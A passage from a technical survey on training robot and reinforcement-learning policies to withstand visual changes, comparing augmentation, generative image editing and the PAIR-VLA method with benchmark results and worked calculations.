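The 5% figure for a dark sky is probably a misprint for 50%. The study reports seven failures in that condition, which is half of 14 roads. It describes 15 roads, but all its other percentages match their failure counts on 14. If the figure is 50%, the largest gain is 57 points, under moonlight and starlight, rather than 80. With so few roads, the result on a single road changes a percentage by about 7 points.

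Some of the improvement was unrelated to weather. The fine-tuned policy had also been trained on two more roads, and it did better in clear conditions too. The study did not fine-tune a second copy on clean images of the same roads, which would have separated the effect of the extra roads from that of the weather images. Still, the gap between rain and clear weather disappeared. Before fine-tuning, the car completed 42% of the roads in rain and 64% in clear weather. Afterward, it completed 78% in both.

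The results in rain are the best evidence that the filters helped with a change they did not imitate, because the training set included filters for fog, snow, brightness and contrast but none for rain. However, even the fog filter differed from the simulator's fog, and fog remained the hardest condition.

The car also steered less steadily in seven of the eight conditions, and its jitter more than doubled in clear weather. Part of the unsteadiness may come from the roads that only the fine-tuned policy completed, which were probably harder. The car's average time on completed roads rose from 28.3 to 34.9 seconds in clear weather but fell in rain, snow and all the dark conditions, so the training did not slow it in general.

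### Why strong augmentation can destabilise value learning

When DAVE-2 trains on a blurred image, its target is the controller's recorded command, which does not depend on the blur. A Q-network's target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′), is not fixed, because it depends partly on the network's own estimates for the next image o′. If the program also augments o′, the target changes with every random draw.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and both actions available in the next state are worth 8. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Now suppose an overlay on the next image raises or lowers the estimate for each action by 2, independently and with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 10 in three of the four combinations and 6 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The target therefore varies between 10 and 6.4, and its average of 9.1 is too high. Training then uses these inflated values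 to compute targets for earlier states, which spreads the error to them.

SVEA, a method that Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2021, keeps strong augmentation out of the target. It updates the Q-network on two versions of the current image, one with strong augmentation and one without:

y = r + γQ̄(o′, a′)

L = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(τ(o), a) − y)²

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, and a′ is the policy's action for o′. The network is trained to predict the same target for o and τ(o), and that target is computed from an image without strong augmentation. The policy also trains without strong augmentation.

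A recent comparison suggests that this works, at least on average. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on six movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. All nine trained in unchanged scenes and were then tested in scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. In the test scenes, SVEA averaged a return of 726 on the movement tasks and 83 on the arm tasks, compared with 626 and 41 for DrQ-v2, which uses only random shifts. SVEA learned the movement tasks in fewer episodes than DrQ-v2 but needed more for the arm tasks.

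### Augmentation for agents that plan

The effect of augmentation is harder to control when an agent plans with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. TD-MPC2, the method on which Park and colleagues built VIGOR, first turns the camera image into a short list of numbers, z. It then predicts how z would change over the next few steps under many possible action sequences, and executes the first action of the best one. If a new background distorts z, every later prediction is based on the wrong numbers.

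An earlier attempt to solve this problem is Dr. G, by Ha, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Dream to Generalize*, which first appeared at a conference in 2023. It modifies Dreamer, an agent that learns by acting in the predictions of its own world model. Dreamer's training includes reconstructing the camera image from z, so z has to contain the background as well as what matters for the task. Dr. G replaces this reconstruction with three other objectives:

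1. It makes a shifted copy and an overlaid copy of each image. The encoding of the shifted copy must match that of the overlaid copy of the same image better than those of other images in the batch.
2. The world model's prediction of z must match the encoding of the actual overlaid image in the same way.
3. A further network must be able to infer which action the agent took from two successive predictions.

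The matching objective is the logarithm of the share that the correct pair has among all pairs:

log [exp(m₊) / (exp(m₊) + Σ exp(mᵢ))]

where m₊ is the similarity score of the correct pair and the mᵢ are the scores of the wrong ones. If the correct pair scores 3 and two wrong pairs score 1 and 0, the share is about 84%. Training pushes it towards 100%.

Ha and colleagues trained Dr. G on plain backgrounds and tested it with natural videos behind the figure. On the walking task with the harder videos, Dr. G scored 782, compared with 381 for the best earlier method and 1 for the original Dreamer. It had the highest score in 10 of 12 such tests, though with only three training runs for each. These tests suit the training well, because the photographs overlaid during training resemble background videos.

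Dr. G did much less well in the broader comparison by Park and colleagues, where it scored slightly below the unmodified DreamerV3. Dr. G is built on an older version of Dreamer, so its three objectives may still be useful, but its advantage over the original Dreamer was not enough to make it competitive by 2026.

VIGOR applies strong augmentation to only half of each training batch:

1. Shift every image slightly, and blend a random photograph into half of them.
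2. Encode these images and let the world model predict the following steps. Penalise the squared distance between each prediction and the encoding of the actual later image, which is shifted but has no overlay.
3. Penalise the difference between the encodings of a frame with and without the overlay.

Like SVEA's target, the target in the second step contains no strong augmentation. The table shows returns in changed scenes, averaged over ten training seeds.

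| Method | Plans or learns with a world model | Movement tasks | Arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | No | 726 | 83 |
| SimGRL | No | 710 | 40 |
| SRM | No | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | Yes | 663 | 45 |
| Dr. G | Yes | 624 | 54 |
| VIGOR on TD-MPC2 | Yes | 778 | 132 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | Yes | 768 | 98 |

VIGOR improved both agents it was added to. It beat SRM by 3.4% on the movement tasks and by 44% on the arm tasks. Most of the 44% lead comes from two of the four arm tasks, inserting a peg and opening a door. VIGOR's average return for fitting a nut onto a peg was the best of several poor results, at 15.5.

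An experiment on two tasks from each group shows why the batch is split. It compares four versions of VIGOR that differ only in which images they augment.

| Augmentation during training | Movement tasks | Arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on every image | 690 | 113 |
| Overlay on every image | 399 | 149 |
| Shift and overlay on every image | 516 | 189 |
| Shift on every image, overlay on half | 823 | 238 |

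On the movement tasks, agents trained with an overlay on every image never reached a good return, even in clean scenes, and their results varied enormously. On the arm tasks, where the test scenes differed more from the training scenes, agents trained this way still did better than those trained with shifts alone. Using the overlay on half of the images worked best for both groups of tasks, but the best share may differ for other tasks.

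### Which unseen changes improve

VIGOR's training never includes changes in the position or colour of the light, yet the agent performed well under both. Park and colleagues argue that this robustness comes from keeping encodings and predictions consistent, whichever augmentation is used. As evidence, they report that average scores stayed high when they replaced the overlay augmentation with random convolution or with SRM's removal of frequency bands.

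The results for separate factors are less favourable to this argument. With random convolution, which changes colours, VIGOR did well under new colours but much worse with videos in the background, so the choice of augmentation still affects which changes the agent can withstand.

Every method in the comparison failed under camera rotation. VIGOR handled small camera displacements well, and random shifts in training have a similar effect on the image. Rotation changes the perspective and can hide parts of the scene or move the figure out of view, and none of the augmentations imitate these effects. Park and colleagues name the failure under rotation as VIGOR's main limitation.

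In clean scenes, VIGOR reduced final performance only slightly. After a tenth of the usual training, its normalised score was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for TD-MPC2. But it takes more computing time, mainly to load and blend the photographs. On the same graphics processor, its score averaged 0.17 below TD-MPC2's over the first 24 hours and was still 0.12 below at the end.

### Staged training for robot policies

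Large policies trained by imitation avoid unstable value targets, but training them partly on damaged images can still make them worse at ordinary scenes. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training in two stages. In the first, the policy receives corrupted instructions and then altered images, both with increasing severity. For images, severity is the relative change in pixel values, the share of the picture covered, or the size of a rotation or shift relative to the permitted maximum. In the second stage, the policy trains only on clean demonstrations.

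Xie and colleagues applied the method to three VLAs and tested them on LIBERO. They used twelve kinds of image change in training and kept four others, all forms of noise that changes over time, only for the tests. The table gives average success rates before and after training.

| Policy | Clean images | Trained image changes | Untrained noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.3% → 69.3% | 47.0% → 51.3% | 68.6% → 68.6% |
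| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% → 95.8% | 92.8% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 95.0% |
| π0 | 89.8% → 92.5% | 84.7% → 91.0% | 91.4% → 92.0% |

Success in clean scenes therefore fell by at most one point. Gains on the image changes used in training were modest, and much of π0's average gain came from shifted images, where its success rose from 52.5% to 88.8%. Success with corrupted instructions improved far more, rising from 47.1% to 68.1% for OpenVLA on the types used in training.

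The last column shows no clear gain, but it is a weak test of transfer. The untrained noise had lowered success by less than two points for OpenVLA and one point for OpenVLA-OFT, and not at all for π0, so there was almost nothing to recover. All four types also resemble noise used in training. Testing with a new tablecloth or a moved lamp would have been more informative.

A policy can still fail under a type of change it was trained on if the change is stronger than in training. STRONG-VLA's training includes Gaussian noise, and OpenVLA trained with this method succeeded in 65% of noisy episodes in the main test. In a separate comparison with different settings, its success rate under Gaussian noise was 1.0%, while OpenVLA trained with another method, RobustVLA, reached 60.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute this gap to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. When the colours changed instead,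 the success rate was 69.3% with STRONG-VLA and 38.1% with RobustVLA.

The evidence that two stages work better than one is mixed. After the first stage, OpenVLA's success rate on the image changes used in training was 45.0%, lower than before any of this training. The second stage, on clean demonstrations, raised it to 51.3%, but mixing clean and altered examples in a single stage gave almost the same result, 51.1%. The difference was larger for corrupted instructions, with success rates of 68.1% for two stages and 65.6% for one. A builder concerned only with images could probably use the simpler single-stage method.

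Xie and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real robot arm, running 10 trials of each of two tasks per condition. The number of successes out of 20 rose from 6 to 12 with altered colours and fell from 18 to 16 with clean images. Both differences could be due to chance.

### Scenes chosen by an adversary

All the methods above sample changes at random, so they improve average performance. Training for the worst case requires searching for the scenes in which the policy fails. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) does this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters make and serve soup.

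Their adversary changes the game world, not just the agent's view of it. Before an episode starts, it can put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or put onions in an empty pot. The number of changes is limited, and the result must be a situation that could occur in normal play. The policy reads an exact description of the game's grid rather than a camera image, so the experiment tests how it handles unfamiliar arrangements of objects, not how well it sees them.

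The adversary searches for harmful arrangements without playing out each one. It records ordinary episodes and uses the policy's gradient to estimate how much each possible change would lower the probability of the actions the policy originally chose. It adds up each change's estimates over the episode and combines the changes with the largest totals. It leaves out changes that often occur in normal play, because the policy has already trained on them.

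Simply training on these arrangements may fail. If a misplaced onion makes the agent stand still, it never serves any soup and receives no reward from which to learn. Wang and Liu therefore begin with a stage of supervised learning. In the usual kitchen, the policy must keep its original action probabilities. In an altered kitchen, it must imitate a softened version of what it would have done without the change:

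p(a) = exp(xₐ/T) / Σ exp(x_b/T), summed over all actions b

Here xₐ is the network's score for action a, and a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more equal. If two actions score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 4. The softer target gives the agent a reasonable starting point but leaves it room to act differently. Copying the original probabilities exactly could teach the agent to ignore the new objects, which would be a mistake if, for example, the pot already contained onions.

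In the second stage, the agent trains with ordinary reinforcement learning in a mix of usual, random and adversarial kitchens. Wang and Liu report that this made agents much more robust to such changes than existing methods did, and even improved their play in the usual kitchen. The extra training usually took less time than the original training. However, Overcooked has few objects and a small set of possible changes, so the adversary can score every change. A kitchen seen through a camera has far too many possible arrangements for that.

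## Training on images altered by generative models

Generative augmentation uses a generative model to alter recordings from a real robot, for example by painting in a new tablecloth, and adds the altered images to the training data. Blending a photograph into the camera image takes little computation, but the result doesn't look like a new tablecloth, and a simulator can render one only after someone has built the scene. Researchers have so far used generative augmentation mainly for policies that learn by imitation, including every policy in the ReShoot and RoboAug experiments below.

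### From one recording to several

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record a demonstration, including the camera images, the robot's position and its actions.
2. Find the regions of each image that matter for the task, such as the arm and the mug, with a segmentation network, which assigns pixels to objects.
3. Have a generative model repaint everything else. Alternatively, have a video model re-render the whole clip, guided by its outlines.
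4. Label each new image with the action recorded for the original.
5. Train on a mixture of original and new images.

Reusing the recorded actions means nobody has to operate the robot again. It is also the main source of errors, because a recorded action is right for the new image only if the change is task-preserving.

GenAug (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023) and ROSIE (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work by using text-to-image diffusion models to paint new objects and backgrounds into individual robot images. *Diffusion Augmented Agents* (2024) edited whole episodes more consistently. It made five altered copies of each image from 300 successful episodes in a simulated room. A policy trained on the enlarged set reached its target more often in rooms with new colours and objects.

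### ReShoot: re-rendering the whole clip

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) re-renders the complete recording without segmentation. A vision-language model describes the scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video diffusion model then generates a new clip from this description and the outlines in each recorded frame. It generates the external and wrist camera views separately, using the same description and random seed. Another network sharpens the frames, and the vision-language model rewrites the instruction to match, for example by changing "black bowl" to "red metal bowl". Because the video model starts from noise and receives only outlines from the recorded frames, the appearance of the whole scene changes, not just the bowl.

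Kim and colleagues added 1,000 re-rendered demonstrations to 1,693 recorded LIBERO demonstrations, each a single new version of a recording. They trained three copies of OpenVLA-OFT for the same number of steps, all with that policy's standard image augmentation. They then ran 2,000 standard LIBERO episodes and 2,395 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one trial per task. The table gives success rates in per cent and also splits the LIBERO-Plus results by task group.

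| Training data | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 96.9 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 87.0 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Half recorded, half re-rendered | 96.5 | 85.5 | 92.8 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Re-rendered only | 77.0 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 65.7 | 72.2 | 44.7 |

The mixture's overall gain on LIBERO-Plus is therefore 3.2 points, mostly from the Goal and Long groups. Compared with the policy trained only on recordings, the mixture gained 22.5 points under camera changes and 12.1 under sensor noise, although ReShoot edits neither. It gained 7 points under new background textures, which ReShoot does edit. About a third of the episodes had new textures, so they account for about 2.3 of the 3.2 points. The camera result must therefore come from a much smaller group of episodes.

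Success under changed lighting did not improve, even though the edited descriptions often changed words about light. Success with altered instructions fell more than success under any other kind of change. Kim and colleagues blame the rewriting step, which changed the wording in 26% to 48% of the re-rendered episodes, depending on the group, while the benchmark kept its own phrasing.

They also tested two real robots. The first had 43 demonstrations with a red cube, plus a re-rendered copy of each with a blue cube. When both cubes lay on the table and the instruction named the blue one, the policy trained only on recordings failed in all 21 trials and the augmented policy succeeded in 9. With the red cube alone, the augmented policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and the recordings-only policy in 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The second robot had 100 demonstrations with black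 objects and seven recoloured copies of each. With coloured objects, augmentation raised the number of successes from 0 to 19 out of 40. The re-rendered clips already contained the test colours, so these trials show that generated demonstrations can replace real ones for a colour the builder expects, but they don't test colours that nobody anticipated.

### What explains the camera and noise gains?

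Kim and colleagues suggest that a policy that sees the same movement in different surroundings learns to rely less on appearance and more on the structure of the scene. In their measurements, re-rendering changed appearance but largely preserved structure. Pixels in the external view changed by an average of 81 levels out of 255, while the outlines before and after had a correlation of 0.80. The policy trained only on re-rendered clips did far worse overall than the recorded-only policy but beat it under camera changes, so the camera gain comes from the re-rendered clips.

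The rest of the explanation is less well supported. Each re-rendered recording had only one new version, so the policy saw each movement in at most two settings. New lighting doesn't change a scene's structure, so a policy that relied on structure should have coped better with it. Kim and colleagues reply that editing a word about lighting changes the rendered light only weakly, but they also argue that editing any word changes the whole image. Moving the camera, by contrast, shifts every outline. The generated outlines differ slightly in position from the recorded ones, which may have had the same effect as the random shifts in ordinary image augmentation.

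A fault in the benchmark may have contributed to the gain. Clémente and colleagues found that the released LIBERO-Plus software appends stray settings to the instruction in most camera tests. If Kim and colleagues used it unchanged, training on varied wording may have helped the policy tolerate the extra text. This could explain only part of the gain, because results on the lighting tests, which have the same fault, did not improve. Camera changes also left more room for improvement, since they hurt OpenVLA-OFT far more than new lighting did in the tests by Fei and colleagues.

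Simple image changes that don't use a generative model can produce a similar pattern. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, blended random photographs into some of the images they used to fine-tune π0.5 with PPO. Compared with PPO on unaltered images, this raised success from 40.7% to 67.8% under sensor noise and from 45.7% to 55.1% under camera changes, but by only about one point under new textures and lighting, where success was already about 95%.

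Kim and colleagues did not compare ReShoot with a stronger version of such simple changes, arguing that colour jitter covers a much narrower range of variation. That comparison is still needed to show whether the generated content matters. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a real robot, with π0.5 learning three tasks by imitation. Their method, also called Augmentron, generates a new table surface or surrounding room once and renders it from every camera position. They compared it with RoboEngine, which generates a separate background for each frame, and with simple noise and other distortions applied everywhere except on the robot and the task objects.

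| Training data | Steps | Usual scene | Extra objects | Steel table surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 30,000 | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half recorded, half Augmentron | 30,000 | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| One third recorded, two thirds Augmentron | 45,000 | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Recorded plus RoboEngine | 45,000 | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Recorded plus masked noise | 45,000 | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

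The first two rows are a fair comparison because both policies had the same amount of data and training, and the gain with extra objects is large. Of the other three methods, masked noise did about as well as RoboEngine when extra objects were present and better in the other two conditions. Augmentron scored highest, but its training set was 50% larger than those used for masked noise and RoboEngine. Each figure combines 50 trials on each of the three tasks, with only one trained network per task, so differences of a few points mean little. Visual variety clearly helped this policy, but the evidence that it has to come from a generative model is weak.

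### RoboAug: new backgrounds behind the original pixels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, keep the original pixels of the robot and the objects it handles. For each task, a person draws boxes around these regions in one frame. In the first frame of every other recording, a detector proposes boxes, and a pretrained image network matches each to the most similar annotated region. A tracking network, SAM 2, then follows the regions through the clip and produces a mask M, which is 1 on task-relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. A diffusion model generates a complete background, usually a wood or stone surface, and the new image is

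I_new = M · I_original + (1 − M) · I_background

A second component, the region-contrastive loss, trains the image encoder to give the same object similar features in different scenes. Let uᵢ be the normalised features of region i. For another image p of the same region, the loss is

−log [exp(uᵢ·uₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ)]

where the sum covers all other regions in the batch and τ is 0.07. Suppose a mug's features have a similarity of 0.7 to the same mug in another scene and 0.9 to a bowl, and the batch holds nothing else. The fraction is then about 5%, and training raises it by drawing the two mugs together and pushing the bowl away.

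Wang and colleagues tested the method on three real robots with five tasks each. They trained a separate ACT policy for each task on 50 demonstrations and 250 generated ones. The tests combined new backgrounds, lighting and irrelevant objects.

| Training data | UR-5e | AgileX | Tian Gong 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| With RoboEngine backgrounds | 25% | 32% | 38% |
| With GenAug | 31% | 34% | 42% |
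| With RoboAug | 47% | 60% | 67% |

Part of RoboAug's lead comes from the contrastive loss, which can be added to any of these methods. Without it, RoboAug averaged 46% success on three tasks, GenAug 34% and RoboEngine 28%. Adding the loss raised these averages to 56%, 39% and 32%. However, the loss can lower success when used without the attention map that the full method uses to weight the encoder's features. On two tasks, success was 55% with generated backgrounds and no contrastive loss, but 15% with the loss and no attention map, which was no better than with no augmentation.

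Too much generated data can make a policy worse. On one bowl-stacking task, three to eight generated demonstrations for each recorded one worked well, but performance fell rapidly beyond fifteen.

RoboAug also improved performance under new lighting, although it does not deliberately vary the lighting in its images. On LIBERO-Plus, it raised ACT's success rate in lighting tests from 78.9% to 89.6%. Generative augmentation can therefore help with new lighting even though ReShoot did not, but ACT is much smaller than OpenVLA-OFT and may have had more room to improve.

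*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying table height and camera position in simulation improved a VLA's success on a real robot more than varying backgrounds, lighting and extra objects. Changing the table height or camera position usually changes the correct movement too, so developers can't produce this variation by editing the images in a recording with a generative model and keeping the recorded actions.

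### Edits that make the recorded action wrong

Suppose a video model always draws the mug 4 centimetres to the left of its recorded position. The recorded action still reaches for the original position, which is 4 centimetres to the right of the mug in the altered image. If half of the training images have this flaw and the policy can't distinguish them from the others, training with squared error leads it to aim 2 centimetres to the right of every mug. If the video model instead deletes the mug, the policy learns to close its gripper on an empty table.

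Pasting the original pixels back, as RoboAug does, prevents both errors as long as the mask is right. For a re-rendered clip, a program can compare the outlines before and after the edit, or run the same object detector on both images and reject edits in which the target has moved or disappeared. The average correlation between outlines can be high even when a small target has moved or disappeared, because the target contributes little to it. A vision-language model can also check whether an edit matches the request, as one did for Majumdar and colleagues' test images.

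Kim and colleagues did not filter their clips, keeping even the 20.5% whose edited description was the same as the original. They rewrote each instruction from the description without checking what the video showed. If the description mentions a red bowl but the video still shows a black one, the instruction is wrong even though the recorded movement is right. As evidence that such errors were tolerable, they report that policies trained on a mixture of recordings and edited clips did about as well in ordinary LIBERO scenes as policies trained on recordings alone. This check is useful, but it can miss errors that affect only a few tasks.

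Generated textures may also flicker, and objects may change shape between frames or between two cameras. *RoboTransfer* (2025) reports that the output of an earlier video model, Cosmos-Transfer1, gets noticeably worse when the camera moves, as a wrist camera does. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) preserved the robot's shape better when it combined outlines with other guides, including segmentation.

A program can detect inconsistency by matching points between frames about a second apart and measuring how well they fit the geometry of a single scene. NVIDIA uses this test in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). Augmentron avoids much of the inconsistency by reusing one generated scene for the whole clip, which also makes it faster. It processed 30 minutes of recordings from four cameras in 28 minutes, while RoboEngine took over eight hours on the same hardware.

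A flickering background may do little harm to a policy that acts on a single frame. RoboAug uses a new background for every image and still works, and *RoboEngine* (2025) limited its policy to one frame to suit the augmentation. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, changing the random settings at every frame worked better than changing them once per episode, but those images came from a simulator, which draws every object in its correct place. A target that jumps between frames could do more harm, especially to a policy that uses several frames to estimate movement.

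Segmentation fails when the network misses an object or marks the wrong one. The generative model then paints over the target, or the image keeps a piece of the old background. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by annotating 73,749 robot images by hand. Existing detectors had only text descriptions, which made their task harder, and they barely exceeded an average precision of 0.10 for buns, where 1 is perfect. Matching against annotated reference images reached 0.87.

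Better masks also seemed to produce better policies. On two tasks, success was 55% with masks from a detector alone, 68% with RoboAug's masks and 75% with hand-annotated ones. Each figure comes from 40 trials, which is too few to rule out chance as the explanation for either increase. A builder can check the masks against a small sample of hand-annotated frames, especially ones in which the gripper hides the object.

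### Generated images in reinforcement learning

An imitation learner copies recorded actions, whereas a reinforcement learner acts on the image it receives and a simulator calculates the reward from the true state. If the image shows the mug 4 centimetres too far to the left and the arm reaches for it there, the grasp fails and earns nothing. This makes a bad edit easier to notice, since reward falls whenever the edit is used. But training on consistently displaced images still teaches the policy to reach to the right of where the mug appears, just as imitation does, because that action reaches the real mug and earns the reward. If the edit deletes the mug, the policy cannot learn from the reward where to reach.

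The effect of altered images also depends on which network receives them. Besides the policy, PPO trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Grooten and Vanschoren always had the robot act on clean images and blended in photographs only during updates. The policy's success rate fell almost to zero when it received the altered images, but when only the critic received them, π0.5's average on the visual LIBERO-Plus tests rose from 73.9% to 81.7%.

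Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that altered images made the policy's actions so poor that PPO's limit on changes in an action's probability blocked too many updates. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.6 given the clean image and 0.2 given the altered one, the ratio would be 0.33, far outside a band of 0.8 to 1.2, before the policy had learned anything. A second VLA, GR00T N1.5, gained 10 points from random shifts but nothing from overlays, again with only the critic receiving altered images. Grooten and Vanschoren ran each configuration once. They also used no generated images, so generative edits might behave differently. They cite one study, by Gao and colleagues (2026), that changes the style of images inside a learned world model.

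Generating the scene itself, instead of editing images of it, can avoid mismatches between image and state. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design 100 tabletop scenes and a generative model to build their objects and backgrounds in 3D. The simulator records where every generated object is, so the images and the reward are consistent. The study fine-tuned π0, a policy trained by imitation, using a variant of PPO with a reward given only for success. The policy's success rate rose from 9.7% to 79.8% in simulation and from 21.7% to 75% on a real robot.

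Some of that gain probably comes from practice in the simulator rather than from visual variety. Comparing policies trained in different numbers of scenes is a better test of variety. Training in 50 scenes instead of one raised success in unseen scenes by 24.7 points. But adding scenes added new objects as well as new backgrounds, so the comparison does not separate robustness to appearance from skill with new shapes.

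A generative model can also redraw a simulator's output while the robot acts. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, a simulator tracks the true state and sends depth images to a video model, which turns them into realistic camera images. NVIDIA used this to test a humanoid policy trained by imitation, not to train one by reinforcement learning. One version of the policy completed 27 of 32 episodes with generated images and 22 with the simulator's own. Other versions, from different points in training, completed between 4 fewer and 3 more episodes with generated images, so the generated images brought no consistent advantage.

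The model produced about 10 images a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a training run of 37 million steps, the longest in Grooten and Vanschoren, would need about 43 days of processor time for a single camera. Building the scene in advance takes less computation, because an ordinary renderer can then draw the images. *GaussGym* (2025) takes this approach for walking robots, with some scenes made by video-generation models, and reports partial transfer to the real world.

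*VLA-RFT* (2025) replaces the simulator with a learned model that predicts the images that would follow each action. The policy earns rewards for matching reference trajectories that reach the goal. There is no true state to check the predictions against, so if the model predicts a successful grasp where a real gripper would have missed, the policy can still earn a reward.

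## Guiding how the policy responds to a change

Varied scenes show a policy more of what it may encounter, but the reward only indicates whether the task succeeded. If a robot arm fails to pick up a mug in a scene with a new tablecloth, a second cup and the mug in an unusual place, the reward is 0. This doesn't indicate that the arm should have ignored the cloth and the cup but adjusted to the mug's new position. The policy has to learn this from many episodes in which these things vary separately. Peng and colleagues address this problem, and also build on Liu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning only matched imitation on visual changes. Their method, PAIR-VLA, adds training signals that specify which changes should affect the policy's actions and which should not.

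### Policies that overlook the target

Many policies trained by imitation already respond too little to changes that matter. In one test in *LIBERO-PRO*, the salad dressing was missing, but the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that when asked for an absent object, VLAs usually picked up whatever object was there, often in more than 75% of trials.

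*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) traces part of this problem to a shortcut. A policy can learn to reproduce familiar demonstrations either by finding the named object or by remembering its usual place. After the objects had moved, a VLA reached only 29 of 200. Cutting a direct pathway from the instruction to the actions raised this to 64, and the arm still reached 199 of 200 objects in their original places. The policy had therefore learned more about locating objects than its behaviour showed.

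Training a policy only to ignore irrelevant changes can make this worse. In an invented example, an arm reaches either left or right for a mug, which stands on the left in 75% of episodes. Policy A looks for the mug. It picks the correct side with probability 0.95 on the usual table, but with probability 0.6 when an altered copy of the image shows a patterned cloth. Policy B always reaches left. Training maximizes the success rate on the usual table minus a penalty for acting differently when the cloth appears. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

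D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], summed over all actions a

For policy A, this is 0.95 log(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.4) = 0.33, so its score is 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62. Policy B acts the same with either cloth, so its penalty is zero and its score is 0.75. Policy B therefore scores higher, even though it never looks at the mug. A policy that found the mug equally well on both tables would score 0.95, but training proceeds in small steps and may settle on policy B first.

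### Two altered copies of every image

PAIR-VLA fine-tunes a VLA with PPO in a simulator and adds a second comparison to prevent this outcome:

1. The policy acts on the ordinary image o and collects rewards as usual.
2. For each image, a program makes a task-preserving copy, o_pres. It keeps the pixels of the robot, the target and the plate on which the target belongs, and replaces the rest with a background that the simulator rendered earlier without any objects. This removes distracting objects and changes the table.
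3. The simulator shifts and rotates the target at random and renders the scene again. This is the task-altering copy, o_alt.
4. The same policy processes all three images, and the program compares the resulting action probabilities.

The invariance term penalises a difference between the first two:

L_inv = E[D(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_pres))]

The sensitivity term rewards a difference when the target has moved:

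L_sens = −E[min(c, D(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_alt)))]

Training minimizes the sum

L = L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens

where α and β set the weight of each term. The limit c stops the sensitivity term from growing once the two distributions are far enough apart. Without it, the policy could keep lowering the loss by making its actions ever more different, which would destabilize PPO. Both terms treat the probabilities for the altered copy as a fixed target, so the gradient passes only through those for the ordinary image.

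For OpenVLA, Peng and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.2 and c to 0.8. With these values, the sensitivity term reverses the ranking in the mug example. The divergence between policy A's action probabilities for a mug on the left and for a mug on the right is 2.65, which the limit c reduces to 0.8. The term therefore adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to policy A's score, for a total of 0.78, while policy B stays at 0.75.

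The sensitivity term requires the policy's actions to differ between the two images, but not to be correct. A policy could fully satisfy it by reaching past the mug on one side in the first image and on the other side in the second. The policy never acts on the altered copies, so it receives no reward for them. It therefore has to learn the correct movement from ordinary episodes, in which the target's position also varies.

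π0.5 needs an extra step because it produces movements by flow matching, which gives no explicit action probabilities for PPO or the KL terms to use. Peng and colleagues follow earlier work that adds random noise to each step of this process, so that the probability of a movement can be calculated. The divergences then have a different scale, and for π0.5 they set α and β to 4 and c to 0.08.

### Results in simulation

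The experiments used the robot simulator ManiSkill3 and one kind of task, picking up a named object and placing it on a plate. OpenVLA and π0.5 first learned by imitating about 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner. Each was then fine-tuned using PPO, with or without the extra terms. Training scenes used 16 objects, 16 table textures, one distracting object and fixed lighting.

The tests introduced new textures, 20 new lighting conditions, target positions just outside the training area, or two to eight distracting objects, half of them unfamiliar. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs of 128 episodes per test setting.

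| Policy and training | New texture | New lighting | New target position | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 87.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| OpenVLA, PAIR-VLA | 94.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| π0.5, PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, PPO and invariance | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| π0.5, PPO and sensitivity | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
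| π0.5, PAIR-VLA | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

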